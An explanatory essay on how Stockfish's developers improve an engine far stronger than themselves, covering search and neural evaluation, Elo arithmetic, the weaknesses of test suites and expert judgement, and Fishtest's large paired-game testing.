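# Improving systems their builders cannot judge: what chess engine development shows

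## How chess engines became stronger than the people who write them

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. Engines overtook the human world champions between 1997 and 2006 and have kept improving since. The strongest is Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop in public. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports its 19th win in the Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running contest between engines. None of Stockfish's developers play chess nearly as well as it does. They improve it by making versions of it play each other many thousands of times, and they keep a change only when the results favour it.

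### Search and evaluation

Suppose White is to move. The engine lists White's legal moves, then Black's replies to each, then White's replies to those, down to some depth measured in half-moves, or plies. It scores the position at the end of each line, with a positive number if White stands better and a negative one if Black does. Then it works backwards, assuming that Black always chooses the move leading to the lowest score and White the move leading to the highest. It plays the move that comes out best for White under these assumptions. This procedure is called minimax, and engines run it to depth 1, then 2, then 3, for as long as the clock allows.

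With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking eight plies ahead means examining some 650 billion lines. The Stockfish team estimates in its guide that a full search would reach a depth of only about 8, maybe 10, even at millions of positions per second. Engines search deeper by skipping most of the tree. They drop branches that look poor (pruning), search others less deeply (reductions) and follow forcing moves such as checks further than the rest (extensions). At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considered on average about 1.5 moves per ply out of the 20 to 40 available. As a result, it sometimes overlooks a short forced mate that plain minimax would have found early.

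Every pruning rule is therefore a bet that the discarded lines will seldom matter. Whether it works depends on which positions come up in play and how the engine uses the time it saves, and a programmer cannot determine either by reading the rule.

The evaluation function produces the number at the end of each line. In Stockfish, this function was until 2020 a formula that people had written by hand from chess concepts, such as how active a piece is and whether the game has reached the endgame. In August of that year, the developers added a small neural network called an NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", a type that Nasu had designed in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a shallow, four-layer network that takes the positions of the pieces relative to the kings and outputs a single score. Because one move changes only a few of the inputs,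 the engine can update the calculation instead of starting again, and an ordinary processor can run it fast enough to use in a search.

According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the network on millions of positions, each scored by a search of moderate depth, rather than writing its chess knowledge by hand. The network thus learned to estimate immediately what the old formula needed a search to find. It ran at about half the speed of the formula but more than made up for it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) reports that to match the strength of Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine with a much larger network, Stockfish had to search about 81,000 positions with its network and about 4,100,000, roughly fifty times as many, with the hand-written formula.

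Stockfish's developers removed the handwritten evaluation formula from the code in August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, was the first release to rely on networks alone. By 2026 the training data contained hundreds of billions of positions scored by one of Leela's networks, with no person judging which side stood better at any point in the process.

### Passing the champions

IBM's computer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in February 1996. IBM's paper *Deep Blue* reports that the company's engineers strengthened the evaluation function and the endgame databases before the rematch, and hired more grandmasters to advise them. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch, says that one of these grandmasters, Joel Benjamin, worked full time from August 1996 on testing and developing the machine's chess knowledge. Benjamin could still look at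 a move by Deep Blue and tell the engineers what was wrong with it. The machine, which evaluated about 200 million positions per second on purpose-built chips, won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5.

The argument continued after one narrow win on special hardware, and three matches between champions and commercial programs in 2002 and 2003 were drawn. Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion, then played Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on a dual-core machine, in Bonn. FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006) gives the dates as 25 November to 5 December 2006 and the score as 4–2 to the computer. Kramnik drew four games and lost two. The grandmaster Müller (2020), in *Historical riddle*, called the match "the last big man-vs-machine match".

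Chess engines kept improving at about the same pace as they overtook human players. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the top program's rating from 1984 to 2018 on a Swedish list, whose compilers play programs against one another on standard hardware. The rating rises in close to a straight line, with one modest jump in 2008 that came partly from faster computers. The pace does not change noticeably around 1997 or 2006. If developers had needed to out-think their programs to improve them, we would expect progress to have slowed around those years.

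Games on equal terms no longer show how far engines are ahead, because humans don't score often enough to measure the gap. Handicap games give a better idea. In March 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reported, in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), on a challenge in which a version of Leela started each game without its queen and its opponent started without one knight. A grandmaster would normally resign when that far behind. Against titled players, at three minutes a side with no added time, Leela scored over 86% across the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and eventually Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, beat it by 20 to 14. No other entrant managed an even score. Kaufman expects Leela's results to worsen as the time limit grows.

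### What a rating difference means

Developers express progress in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts the score of a match between them. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With *d* = 100, for example, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or 0.562, and the expected score is 1/1.562, or 0.640. The stronger player should score 64 points in 100 games.

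| Rating difference | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

When two players are nearly equal, the expected-score curve is almost straight, with a slope of ln(10)/1600. One extra Elo point therefore raises the expected score by about 0.14 percentage points, or roughly one and a half points in a thousand games. Most single improvements to a mature engine are about that size, which is why so much of the method is statistical.

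The formula can also convert a result into a rating difference. When the Stockfish developers tested their first network in 2020, it played 60,000 fast games against the hand-written evaluation, winning 24,193, losing 8,543 and drawing 27,264. Counting each draw as half a point, the network scored 37,825 points, or 63.0%, which corresponds to a rating difference of 93 Elo.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful on this scale. To rate a single player, someone has to fix another player's rating as an anchor, and lists with different anchors and opponents disagree. The difference also depends on how the match was set up. The Stockfish team gives the example of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. This is a convincing victory, but the score is only 58.5%, or about 60 Elo. Starting games from positions that already favour one side produces fewer draws and a larger Elo difference.

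The Stockfish team measured Stockfish 16 at up to 50 Elo above version 15, and Stockfish 17 at up to 46 above version 16. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 over version 17. Stockfish 19, released on 5 September 2026, gained up to 44 over version 18. Under the Elo formula, a 44-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of 56.3%. Stockfish 19 also won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost against version 18. A game pair is two games from the same opening with colours swapped.

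These figures are all best cases from matches between an engine and its own predecessor, so adding them up would not give the gain against other opponents. Still, engines have clearly become stronger. *PAWN* (2026), a paper on the value of chess pieces, gives ratings of 2747 for the original Stockfish and 3692 for Stockfish 18. Taken at face value, these ratings mean the original would be expected to score less than half a point in 100 games against Stockfish 18.

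### What the authors know about their engine

Stockfish's developers can read all of its code and explain what each pruning rule does and how the network arrives at its score. They also know a good deal about where the engine goes wrong, or once did. *Interview with Tord Romstad, Joona Kiiski, Marco Costalba* (2010) dates from when Stockfish was the second-strongest engine in the world. In it, Kiiski, the best chess player of the three, listed some of the engine's weaknesses. For instance, it misjudged certain blocked positions until it was too late, and it overrated advanced pawns that the opponent's pieces could blockade. So a weaker player can sometimes recognise a whole class of mistake in a far stronger one, particularly when the consequences show up later in the game.

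Tord Romstad, who created the program on which Stockfish is based, could not fully explain why Stockfish played endgames so well. When an interviewer asked him, he said it was "somewhat mysterious even to me". The code contained little endgame knowledge beyond what a beginner's book would cover. Romstad's best guess was that the search happened to be especially efficient in endgames, but his evidence was indirect. On an iPhone, where the search ran slowly, the endgame was the engine's weakest stage. Stockfish's evaluation was still written by hand at the time, so its developers could read every piece of chess knowledge in the program.

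Fifteen years later, users of a computer chess forum argued over a sudden gain of about 10 Elo after nine months with little progress. Uski (2025), in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, wrote with a winking face that nobody knew where the gain came from and that Stockfish development was "pure trial and error". That overstates the case. Another user, Stefan Pohl, named two causes: a change that speeds up many copies of the engine running on one machine, and a new kind of network input that records which pieces are under threat. The announcement of Stockfish 18 lists both among its main improvements. The developers had reasons for trying these ideas and could say afterwards roughly what each was for.

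The developers could not tell in advance how much an idea would improve the engine. Even the explanation afterwards relied on test results. When Uski objected that the first change had gained nothing on one testing site, Pohl replied that the site did not test the setting in which it helps. Pohl also feared that progress would stall again once the new inputs had been tuned, but Stockfish 19 came out nine months later with a 44-point gain.

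### Judging a move and judging a player

A grandmaster may find two moves equally sound when Stockfish scores one slightly higher. To know for certain which is better, we would need to know how the game ends after each move with perfect play on both sides. Computers have worked that out only for positions with very few pieces left. In all other positions, any judgement about a move is an estimate, and when a human and Stockfish disagree, the human's estimate is the less reliable one.

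People can find out which of two chess engines is stronger without judging any of their moves. The engines play, the rules decide who has won, and somebody adds up the points. A person who has known the rules for a week can check that a position is checkmate. The winning engine may have played dozens of poor moves that the score does not identify, but people can trust the score as a comparison of players far stronger than themselves.

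A result of this kind is a ground-truth outcome, meaning that the rules or the world determine it, not anyone's opinion. Outcome-based evaluation judges a system by its results, without judging the decisions that led to them. A proxy is anything people measure in place of what they care about. In chess, proxies include a grandmaster's approval, the number of positions an engine searches per second, and the engine's own score for a position. Proxies can be misleading. Judged by speed, the neural network of 2020 made Stockfish much worse, since it roughly halved the rate at which the engine could evaluate positions, but the developers adopted it because the engine won with it.

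Chess engine developers have long improved programs that they cannot judge move by move. A typical improvement is worth only about one extra point in a thousand games, so they need a great many games to detect it. Their method works because a rule settles every game, and because games take so little computing that volunteers' computers can play them by the tens of thousands through Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* system. Much of the work that people now hand to AI systems has no such rule and cannot be tested so easily.

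## Choosing the judge: expert opinion, test positions or game results

Programmers call a proposed change to an engine's code, settings or neural network a patch. To find out whether a patch helps, a developer can ask a strong player to look at the engine's moves, run the engine on positions with known answers, or play games and count the points. Playing games is by far the slowest method, because it takes thousands of games to detect a small improvement. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, once thought this ruled out testing with games. A contributor to the forum thread *tactical play or positional play for chess engine* quoted him as saying "you'll never play enough games to show a 10-point improvement". But the two quicker methods only work if somebody already knows the right move.

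### Expert opinion

Joel Benjamin could correct Deep Blue in 1996 because he understood some positions better than the machine did. Stockfish's developers have no such advantage over their engine. They also cannot judge its strategy with unit tests, in which the programmer writes down the right output and the computer checks for it. A speaker quoted in Chess for All Ages' *Chess Engines* (2015) explained that programmers can test whether an engine's moves are legal, or at least not terrible, but cannot test its strategy because they do not know the correct move.

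Experts can also be wrong about which changes help. Tord Romstad wrote in the same forum thread that new chess knowledge quite commonly made a program play "optically" better, with moves that looked more intelligent and purposeful, but weakened it by a few Elo. A programmer could often point to games the program had won thanks to the new knowledge, but it was much harder to notice the unexpected ways in which that knowledge made the program lose others.

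The way engines work explains this. A rule in the evaluation function affects every position the engine scores, but an observer sees only the few that reach the board. The rule also takes time to compute, so the engine searches less deeply, and an observer can't see the lost depth in any single move. Reading the code doesn't solve the problem either. Another contributor to the thread cited the programmer C. Donninger, who had found that removing a bug can make an engine weaker, even though any expert would have approved the repair.

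### Test positions and their answers

Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec published the best-known early test suite in 1982. In half of its 24 positions the best move is tactical, and in the other half it is a pawn lever, an advance that challenges the opponent's pawns. According to Kopec Chess Services' *Test Information*, the player has two minutes per position to name up to four moves in order of preference. The best move earns one point if listed first, a half if second, a third if third and a quarter if fourth. A table converts the total into a rating. For instance, a score of 9 to 12 corresponds to 2000–2199.

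Benn and Kopec, in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, ran a version of the test on six commercial programs. Four of them also had ratings on the Swedish list, each based on hundreds of games. Apart from one tie, the test put the four in the same order as the list, though it rated them about 170 to 260 points higher. That is a respectable result for 48 minutes of computing per program. Benn and Kopec recommended the test for "quick-and-dirty" estimates but acknowledged that programmers might have tuned their engines to the 24 positions.

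Marsland had already raised that danger in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited*, and considered the suite too small and narrow to measure performance. Marsland had little doubt that the top programs of 1989 could be tuned to solve all twelve tactical positions, but asked how much average playing strength they would lose as a result. The scores also no longer tracked progress. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, solved 17 positions in 1989. The program Belle had scored 18.25 in 1981, yet Marsland was sure that programs with similar scores in 1989 were stronger than Belle had been.

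The Strategic Test Suite, which Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan started around 2008, is much larger. It has 1,500 positions, 100 for each of 15 themes such as knight outposts or play in the centre. An engine earns 10 points for the listed best move and fewer for listed alternatives.

The answers came largely from engines. Natarajan, who posted *'STS' Test Suite* as swami, took most of the first hundred positions from Rybka's games and kept a position only if Rybka scored the best move more than 0.2 pawns above the runner-up. For a later theme, Corbit wrote in *Bishop Verses Knight EPD test suite* that they began with about 200 candidates and analysed each for at least an hour with Rybka and with several other top engines. He guessed that each theme took about 1,000 hours of processor time. A move therefore counted as correct if a person had picked it to illustrate a theme and the best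 engines of the day also chose it.

Engines have since become much stronger, and some of the suite's answers now look wrong. For *Strategic Test Suite (STS)* (2021), jomega ran Stockfish 14 on the suite for three seconds per position. It failed to choose the listed best move in 220 of the 1,500 positions, and in 67 of those its move earned no points. In one of the 220, the suite gave 10 points for a queen move and only 5 for a quiet bishop move. In a deeper search, Stockfish scored the bishop move at 6.1 pawns and the queen move at 4.2. jomega proposed changing the answer, but also noted that White wins with any of the listed moves. The suite had therefore penalised engines for a choice that need not affect the result of a game.

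Extra thinking time can even lower an engine's score. In another position, jomega found that Stockfish chose the listed move, worth 10 points, after 0.08 seconds, but switched to a move worth 2 points after three seconds. When it searched a little deeper, it returned to the listed move.

rebel13.nl (2022) called the suite "completely outdated", with top engines about 500 Elo stronger than those of 2008. The site re-analysed all 1,500 positions with Stockfish 15 and Leela, and published a separate set of answers from each. One reason for the decay, Corbit wrote in the thread *Tony's positional test suite*, is that stronger engines find concrete tactics in positions that once seemed purely strategic. He suggested updating such suites by running strong programs for four hours per position and awarding points in proportion to their scores. This gives better answers, but they are still engine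 evaluations, which the next generation of engines may overturn too.

### Solving more positions and winning more games

Engines that score higher on test suites tend to be stronger, but this correlation is little help in comparing two versions of one engine that differ by a few lines of code, which is what a developer usually needs to do. The developer jdart pointed out that a good program weighs over a hundred positional factors. When two moves are close, a small change to one weight can change which one the engine picks without making it play worse overall. Corbit expected the suite to help most with engines that ignored its themes altogether, and even then he would not promise that they would win more games.

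Positions with a long forced mate are a useful test because their correct answers are not a matter of opinion. In 2026 Jouni Uski gave three versions of Stockfish ten seconds on each of 600 positions with a forced mate in 16 moves or more, and posted the results in *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11*. Stockfish 11, which predates the engine's neural network, found 288 of the mates. Stockfish 18 found 268, and Stockfish 19 found 243, though it is by far the strongest player of the three. A specialised program called Huntsman found 443. Uski attributed the reversal to speed, since Stockfish 11 examines about three times as many positions per second as Stockfish 19. Another user cautioned that results vary from run to run when an engine uses six processor cores. Even so, the results do not reflect the large gain in playing strength since Stockfish 11.

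A more disputed example is Crystal, an engine Joseph Ellis derived from Stockfish in 2019. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Crystal*, it discards fewer lines to avoid the rare blind spots that heavy pruning causes, and it can detect fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Connor McMonigle, a regular on a computer chess forum, claimed in 2023 that Crystal is more than 100 Elo weaker than Stockfish but does slightly better on tactical test positions. He argued that it is weaker because an engine that prunes less spends time on lines that usually turn out to be bad.

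McMonigle was answering amchess (2023), who develops another Stockfish derivative and took nearly the opposite view in *Stockfish randomicity*. amchess said that Crystal solves many more hard positions than Stockfish given reasonable time, and that testing over thousands of quick games favours heavy pruning and produces a "bullet monster", an engine suited only to very fast chess. He preferred 200 slow games from positions that a knowledgeable player had selected, arguing that a well-chosen sample can be smaller, as in election polling. But he had run such a match twice, taking more than ten days, and Stockfish won the first by three games and lost the second by a similar margin. McMonigle replied that each game is like tossing a weighted three-sided coin, and that 200 tosses are too few however good the starting positions are.

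McMonigle is right about the statistics, as amchess's two matches illustrate. The figure of 100 Elo is less certain, since nobody in the thread posted a measurement. Crystal's author, jhellis3 (2020), had reported in *Crystal Update* that an earlier version showed no apparent loss of strength. amchess also has a fair point about purpose. He was building a tool for correspondence players, who may analyse one position for days. Solving hard positions is much closer to their goal than winning fast games.

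Test positions remain useful for narrower jobs. One developer in the thread *Q for Dann and Swami* ran the Strategic Test Suite to spot bugs but did not tune the engine to it. Stockfish's developers count the forced mates their engine finds. They had accepted a simplification but reversed it in August 2025 because it made the engine worse at finding mates, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250830-1306* (2025).

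### Ranking champions with a weaker judge

José Raúl Capablanca, who became world champion in 1921, could never have played Garry Kasparov, so comparing them requires someone to judge their moves. In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) used Crafty as the judge, although the engine was weaker than many of the players it assessed. They had it search more than 37,000 positions from the world championship matches of 14 champions between 1886 and 2006, each to a fixed depth of about 12 plies. For every move, they recorded how far Crafty's score for the champion's choice fell below its score for the move it rated highest. Capablanca had the smallest average gap, but Vladimir Kramnik ranked first when they adjusted for the difficulty of the positions.

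Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the method measures how closely someone plays like Crafty. Crafty would come first by definition, and stronger engines might do worse the further they surpassed it. Riis cited a crushing bishop move that Kasparov played against Nigel Short in Zurich in 2001, which was perhaps the only way to win. Crafty rated the move more than two pawns worse than its own choice and did not include it among its 20 best moves.

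The same page carried a letter from Guid and Bratko, which they had sent independently of Riis's article to answer readers who thought Crafty too weak for the job. They defended their method with some simple probability. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability *p* and the judge finds it with probability *q*. There are also *n* inferior moves, and anyone who errs is equally likely to pick any of them. The judge gives credit when both find the best move or when both make the same mistake. If the two err independently, the player's apparent accuracy is

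apparent accuracy = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) / *n*

If the judge is right 70% of the time and each position has ten inferior moves, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time will appear to find it 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of the time. The percentages are wrong, but the order is right, and the player closest to the judge's own strength gains no advantage. Under these assumptions, the order is right whenever the judge's accuracy, *q*, is greater than 1/(*n* + 1), the accuracy of picking moves at random, which is about 9% here.

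This argument depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose a quiet player finds the best move 80% of the time, in simple positions where the judge is also right 80% of the time. A sharper player finds it 90% of the time, but in complicated positions where the judge is right only 60% of the time. By the same formula, the quiet player appears to be 64.4% accurate and the sharper player 54.4%, so the judge ranks them in the wrong order. Analysing more games would not help, because the same bias would affect them all. Capablanca did prefer simple positions, and Guid and Bratko said that his result should be read with this in mind.

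Guid and Bratko later repeated the analysis with stronger engines and at search depths from 2 plies upwards. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, they report that Capablanca stayed ahead of Max Euwe, and Euwe ahead of Wilhelm Steinitz, with every engine at every depth. This is good evidence that the ranking did not merely reflect Crafty's style, but these three players' scores were far apart. The choice of engine mattered more among players with closer scores. Crafty put Anatoly Karpov ahead of Kasparov, the stronger engine Rybka 3 reversed them, and Bobby Fischer did significantly better with Rybka 3. In *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, Haworth, Biswas and Regan agree that Crafty's shallow analysis is enough to rank the champions, though not to rate them accurately. They also warn that engines tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement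 between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

A stronger judge reduces these problems but does not remove them. According to CNRS's *When artificial intelligence evaluates chess champions*, Jean-Marc Alliot compared the moves in 26,000 games by champions with Stockfish's choices. But as Riis argued, in a drawn position every move that keeps the draw is equally good against perfect play. Players win by choosing the one most likely to trouble a particular opponent, and evaluating the position alone cannot identify that move.

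With tens of thousands of positions, a weaker judge can tell apart players whose scores differ clearly. But an engine developer compares successive versions, which are usually much closer than that. A patch may well change the kind of position the engine reaches, and such changes mislead the judge.

### How small differences add up over a game

Imagine two engines that play equally well except that one makes a losing move once in 1,000 moves and the other once in 2,000. In a game of 60 moves, the chance of at least one such mistake is

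1 − 0.999^60 = 5.8% for the first engine

1 − 0.9995^60 = 3.0% for the second

If they play each other and all their other games are drawn, the better engine wins about 29 more games per thousand than it loses. That gives it a score of 51.4%, or an advantage of roughly 10 Elo.

An observer judging individual moves would have almost no chance of noticing this. Over 10,000 moves each, or about 170 games, we would expect one engine to make ten losing moves and the other five. Even a very good observer who wrongly condemned only one sound move in a hundred would flag about 100 sound moves from each engine, too many for the real difference of five to be detectable.

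Detecting the gap from results would also take far more than 170 games, because luck affects the score. The advantage of game results is that playing more games reduces this error, while a biased observer who looks at more moves only becomes more confident in the bias.

Averages over moves also fail to distinguish many small errors from a few large ones. In the Lichess forum thread *World champion comparison with centipawns*, a user called OotQ compared a player who loses 0.05 pawns on every move with one who loses a full pawn on every twentieth move and otherwise plays perfectly. Both lose 0.05 pawns per move on average, but OotQ said that the steady player will score much better, and that anyone can check this by modifying an open-source engine. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* summarises a lecture in which Romstad made the general point that practical strength depends mainly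 on the quality of a player's worst moves, more than on the best or average ones. Game results reflect this automatically, because one bad enough mistake loses the game.

### A score that results define

Engines traditionally scored positions in pawns, with 1.0 meaning an advantage worth one pawn. The number lost that meaning as engines came to rely less on counting pieces. Stockfish's developers therefore redefined 1.0 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. A score of 0.0 means that both sides have equal chances and a draw is almost certain. The developers fitted this scale to the results of test games between versions of Stockfish, at 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. The probabilities would differ at another speed or against a weaker player.

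The displayed score is thus a forecast of the result, but it is still a proxy. A patch that added half a pawn to every score would raise the engine's forecasts without improving its play.

Developers also judge training data by game results. Stockfish's network learns to reproduce Leela's evaluations, so it may well learn some of Leela's mistakes, and finding positions that both engines misjudge requires other methods. But the developers do not have to decide how far to trust Leela's evaluations, because they test the newly trained network in games and accept it if the results are good enough.

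### What makes a chess result trustworthy

Game results are such a good judge of chess engines because six conditions hold at once:

1. The rules are applied outside the players. The program that runs the match checks whether a position is checkmate, and an engine cannot gain a point by thinking highly of its own moves.
2. The result is the goal itself. Developers want an engine that wins games, so they count the games it wins. For amchess's correspondence players, who want help with hard positions, this holds only in part.
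3. The result comes fast and cheaply. Before accepting one change in August 2026, Stockfish's developers ran 203,424 short games and 253,488 longer ones, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026). amchess needed more than ten days for 200.
4. An equal opponent keeps the test hard. By 1989 about half the programs could solve nearly all the tactical positions in the Bratko-Kopec test, which left little room to tell them apart. An engine that plays its own previous version meets a stronger opponent each time it improves.
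5. Test games resemble real use. They have the same rules and the same aim as the games people want the engine to win, though they are usually faster, which was the basis of amchess's complaint.
6. A lost test game does no harm. Developers can try an idea that will probably fail, let it lose thousands of games, and throw it away.

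## Designing matches that can detect a small improvement

Most patches that help Stockfish gain only one or two Elo. Luck shifts the score of a thousand-game match by much more than that, so developers need to play a very large number of games and design the matches to reduce the influence of luck.

### How many games it takes

Two equally strong engines will rarely score exactly 50% against each other, because results vary from game to game between wins, draws and losses. The standard deviation measures how far a single result typically lies from the average. In Stockfish's tests it is about 0.236 points per game when the developers count games in pairs, which cancels some of the luck. Over *N* games, the standard deviation of the average score falls to 0.236/√*N*, and 95% of the time the average lands within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value.

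One Elo is worth about 0.00144 points per game. For the 95% margin to be as small as a gain of *d* Elo, we need

1.96 × 0.236 / √*N* = 0.00144 × *d*

which gives *N* ≈ 103,000 / *d*².

| True gain | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 10 Elo | 1,000 |
| 5 Elo | 4,100 |
| 2 Elo | 26,000 |
| 1 Elo | 103,000 |

Even with this many games, a developer detects a true gain only half the time. If a patch really gains 1 Elo, the measured gain is as likely to be below 1 as above it, and anything below 1 is within the margin of error. Detecting the gain 80% of the time takes about twice as many games, or 211,000 for 1 Elo.

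The forum thread *Stockfish* (2025) reproduces the developers' notes on each change, including a typical case from April 2025, when Shawn Xu proposed searching certain lines more deeply. A test of 30,000 fast games measured a gain of 1.26 Elo with a margin of error of 2.0, so the patch might have been harmful. It then passed two tests in much slower games, which took 74,918 and 111,706 games and measured gains of about 1.5 and 1.3 Elo.

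### From 200 games to Fishtest

Computer chess enthusiasts used to judge engines by much shorter matches. Theron (2000), in *I will continue the match until there is a diffence of 7*, replied to a forum member who was pleased that someone would play as many as 200 games. According to the figures in their exchange, a score of 107–93 would show with 80% reliability that the winner was stronger. That score corresponds to a difference of 24 Elo, more than ten times the gain from a typical patch today.

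Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, later argued in *more on engine testing* that 800 games were not enough either. He wrote that if 800-game matches could give identical programs ratings with non-overlapping error ranges, they could not show whether a small change had helped. Rybka's developers reportedly used 80,000 games to measure changes as small as 1 Elo. Hyatt thought measuring changes that small would take hundreds of thousands of games, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

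Stockfish's developers were using far fewer games. Around 2010 Joona Kiiski wrote in the forum thread *Engine Testing* that every patch had to play a 1,000-game match against the original. At the draw rates of the time, such a match had a 95% margin of error of about 17 Elo. That was precise enough to catch the "extremely bad" patches that Kiiski said he often wrote, but not to detect small gains.

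In November 2010, Uski's post *Do You really need 1000s of games for testing?* questioned whether testing required thousands of games. Uski argued that engines' ratings on the public lists hardly seemed to change between 200 and 2,000 games, and that 200 games already contain some 20,000 moves. The programmer H. G. Muller replied that a rating based on 200 games has a standard deviation of about 17 Elo, so more than half of the ratings should move by at least 10 points as more games come in. If they did not, Muller said, something was wrong with the lists. Kai Laskos added that the number of results matters, rather than the number of positions, and that a margin of 3 Elo requires 25,000 to 35,000 games.

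Results that Brian Richardson posted from his engine, Tinker, show how misleading a short match can be. After 246 games, one version led another by 22 Elo, and the rating software gave an 88% chance that it was stronger. After 1,532 games, the other version led by 8 Elo, with an 87% chance of being stronger. After 5,071 games, the two were only about 2 Elo apart.

Uri Blass objected more carefully that nothing in mathematics rules out a set of 200 starting positions so well chosen that the stronger engine always wins a match based on them. This is true, but Blass admitted that he knew of no such set. He also pointed out that the usual error margins assume independent games, which is wrong when two engines play the same opening with both colours. Stockfish's developers later made use of this dependence between games.

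The choice of opponent also affects how many games a developer needs. Marco Costalba, one of Stockfish's authors, wrote in the forum thread *Stockfish question* that a patch worth 3 Elo against a range of other engines might gain 10 Elo against the previous version of the same engine. By the formula above, the larger difference takes about a ninth to a twelfth as many games to detect. Hyatt did not trust such results. One change to Crafty's search had gained 30 Elo against the old Crafty but lost 3 to 5 Elo against other programs. Costalba considered such reversals rare, and guarded against them by discarding any patch that gained less than about 5 to 10 Elo in self-play, a rule that would reject almost every useful patch today.

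Stockfish kept self-play but needed many more games. Until early 2013 only Costalba tested patches, which lucasart called a real bottleneck in the thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*. In the same thread, Gary Linscott announced Fishtest, a system he had built in a few weeks to spread the games over volunteers' computers. Its first scheme tested each patch with 16,000 fast games and then 60,000 slower ones.

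The team considered Fishtest so important that they called the next release Stockfish 3 because of it. According to figures quoted in Chess for All Ages (2015), Stockfish gained 120 Elo in the 12 months after Fishtest began. By April 2015, volunteers' machines had used over 250 years of processor time to play more than 165 million games.

The jump probably had other causes besides better testing. In the thread about the new system, a user called Houdini objected that the real challenge was to design ideas that make a program stronger. But Fishtest also brought in more ideas, because anyone could now see which patches were being tried and submit their own. By May 2014 it had 52 active developers and 744 testers.

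### What happens to a patch

A developer starts by copying Stockfish's code and changing one thing. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* asks for a single idea per test and discourages patches that add ten or more lines. The developer runs the changed engine on a standard benchmark and notes how many positions it searches. This number serves as a signature, since a patch that alters the search normally changes it. The developer then enters the signature, the location of the code and a short description in a web form.

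The server puts the test in a queue. A volunteer's computer, known as a worker, downloads the source code of both versions, a file of opening positions and a program that runs the matches. It compiles the two engines for its processor and measures its own speed. As Costalba explained in *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework*, Fishtest uses this measurement to adjust the thinking time, so that fast and slow machines produce comparable games. Using many different machines also makes the developers less likely to accept a patch that helps on only one type of processor.

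The worker then plays a batch of games, ending some of them early. With the settings in Stockfish's *Running Fastchess*, an engine loses if it scores its own position at −6 or worse for three moves in a row. From move 34, the game is a draw if both engines' scores stay within 0.2 of zero for eight moves. An engine cannot win early just by scoring its own position highly, but two versions with the same evaluation error could both score a winning position near zero, and the game would end as a draw.

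In the most common type of test, a volunteer's computer sends its results to the server every eight games. According to Stockfish's FAQ, a volunteer who switches off the computer loses four games on average, or about two minutes of work at the faster of the two standard speeds.

Fishtest's statistics assume that the chances of each result are the same on every worker. The server checks this with a chi-squared test, which compares each worker's results with the average and estimates whether chance could explain the differences. The test page marks small deviations in green and exceptionally large ones in yellow or red. Such deviations can have causes unrelated to the patch. For example, on some Windows computers that ran the worker inside a Linux subsystem, engines lost many games on time, most likely because of a faulty update to the subsystem.

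The server ends the test once the evidence is strong enough to pass or fail the patch. A patch that passes is tested again in slower games, and if it passes that test too, the maintainers review the code. They can still reject the patch, for instance if it adds too much complexity for a small gain.

### Counting games in pairs

Some openings favour White much more than others, so Fishtest plays its games in pairs to be fair to both versions. Pairing also makes the result more precise, provided the developers count the two games together.

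Suppose White wins both games in a pair. The patch has one win and one loss, which are the two results furthest from the average when each game is counted separately. The pair's combined score is 1–1, which is what we would expect from equal engines. A pair can give the patch 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points, so Fishtest's developers call their method of counting pairs the pentanomial, or five-outcome, model.

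A test from May 2025 shows how much this saves. The patch, by a developer called FauziAkram, played 177,720 slow games and won 45,524, lost 44,920 and drew 87,276. The pairs came out as follows:

| Patch's score in the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91 |
| ½ | 19,130 |
| 1 | 49,813 |
| 1½ | 19,736 |
| 2 | 90 |

The variance is the average squared distance of a result from the mean, or the square of the standard deviation. The mean score per game is so close to ½ here that we can measure from there. Each win or loss is ½ away and contributes ¼, while a draw contributes nothing:

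(45,524 + 44,920) × ¼ / 177,720 = 0.127 per game

For pairs, we measure from 1. A score of 0 or 2 contributes 1, and a score of ½ or 1½ contributes ¼:

[(91 + 90) × 1 + (19,130 + 19,736) × ¼] / 88,860 = 0.111 per pair, or 0.056 per game

The square root of this last figure is the standard deviation of 0.236 that we started with. The number of games needed is proportional to the variance, so pairing saves more than half of them. The patch gained 1.18 Elo, with a margin of error of 0.76 when the games are counted in pairs. If they were counted singly, the margin would be 1.15 and the gain would be barely distinguishable from zero. Both margins are approximate, since the test had no fixed length. At about three minutes per game, the test took roughly a year of computing on a single processor core. Without pairing, a test of the same precision would have taken more than two years.

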